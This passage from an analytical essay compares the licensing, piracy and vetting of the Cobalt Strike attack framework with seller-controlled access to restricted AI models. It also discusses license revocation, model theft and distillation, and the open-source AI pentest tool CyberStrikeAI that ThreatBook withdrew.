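Piracy probably cost Fortra few sales, because most of the pirates were people it would have refused. Cracked copies also come without support and may have had malware added. The leaks may even have helped sales, because a hospital that worries about ransomware gangs has good reason to practice against the tool those gangs use. But defenders have had years to learn to recognize Beacon, so Fortra has to keep changing it to help testers get past them.

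Cobalt Strike has also remained competitive with Metasploit, an open-source attack framework that anyone can download for free. Metasploit's owner, Rapid7, sells a commercial version with more automation, better reports and customer support, and customers evidently pay for these extras even when the attack code is free. Restricted AI models may similarly keep some of their customers after open models catch up, but only if the seller offers more than the model's capabilities.

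In the formula for the remaining cost of restraint, $s$ would be 1 for Cobalt Strike, because all of its income would count as coming from restricted uses. If 70% of demand could pass vetting and a fifth of those buyers gave up on the paperwork, the seller would forgo 44% of its potential income, before the cost of checks. Fortra's real loss is probably much smaller, because many of the buyers it turns away would have pirated the software anyway or are ones it can't legally serve.

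Fortra's survival is a poor measure of the harm the leaks did. Microsoft estimates that the healthcare attacks cost hospital systems millions of dollars and delayed tests and chemotherapy. Hospitals and patients suffered that harm, so it had little direct effect on Fortra's income.

### Software the customer holds and a model the seller runs

A recent security incident at Fortra shows how little control a seller has over software it has already delivered. Harrison (2026), in *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance*, announced on December 7 that Fortra had revoked every current license key after an "AI-driven cybersecurity event". The company took its download server offline and began sending customers new keys for version 4.13.1, which does the same things as 4.13 but rejects the old keys. Fortra was still investigating but believed that the incident had not affected customer information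 or the download packages.

Even so, copies of 4.13 that customers had already installed would keep working until their licenses expired, which for some could take months because Fortra sells licenses by the year. A cracked copy can run indefinitely. By contrast, Anthropic could cut off the forum group's access to Mythos Preview from its own side, and in June it turned off Mythos and Fable for every customer at once.

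| | Cobalt Strike | Claude Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the customer's computers | On servers that Anthropic or a cloud partner controls |
| After the seller withdraws access | Installed copies work until the license expires | Use stops |
| How the seller finds abuse | Scans the internet for illegal servers | Monitors requests, or has software scan the customer's logs |
| If the seller has an outage | Installed copies keep working | The customer loses the tool |

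Cobalt Strike does better in the last row. A tester in the middle of a job could finish it despite Fortra's troubles, but security teams that relied on Mythos in June could not.

Vetting also protects less when the product is a file. Once a version of Cobalt Strike has leaked, anyone can copy it, and refusing a suspicious buyer no longer keeps that version from criminals. Vetting then mainly protects newer versions, so Fortra changes its security controls to block the methods people used to crack older releases. Old copies also become less useful as defenders learn to detect them. A stolen Mythos login, by contrast, gives access only until Anthropic closes the account, so vetting the next customer still matters after a leak.

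This advantage disappears if a thief gets the model's files. A stolen model would also be harder to find than a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. Investigators can look for Beacon's control servers because infected computers have to reach them over the internet, but a stolen model could run in a private data center without being visible to anyone outside. The main obstacle would be the cost of the powerful computers a large model needs, which would stop most small gangs but not a government.

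Distillation copies a model's capabilities without stealing its files. The legal tools that worked for Fortra may be less useful against it, because Fortra's 2023 case included copyright claims over altered code, and a model trained on Claude's answers contains none of Anthropic's code. Anthropic could still argue that the copier broke its terms of use, but if the copier had released the model's weights, a court order against it wouldn't recover the files others had already downloaded.

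A seller that publishes a tool itself faces the same problem. In November 2026 the security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool for penetration testing, because attackers were using it. Independent copies remained available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).
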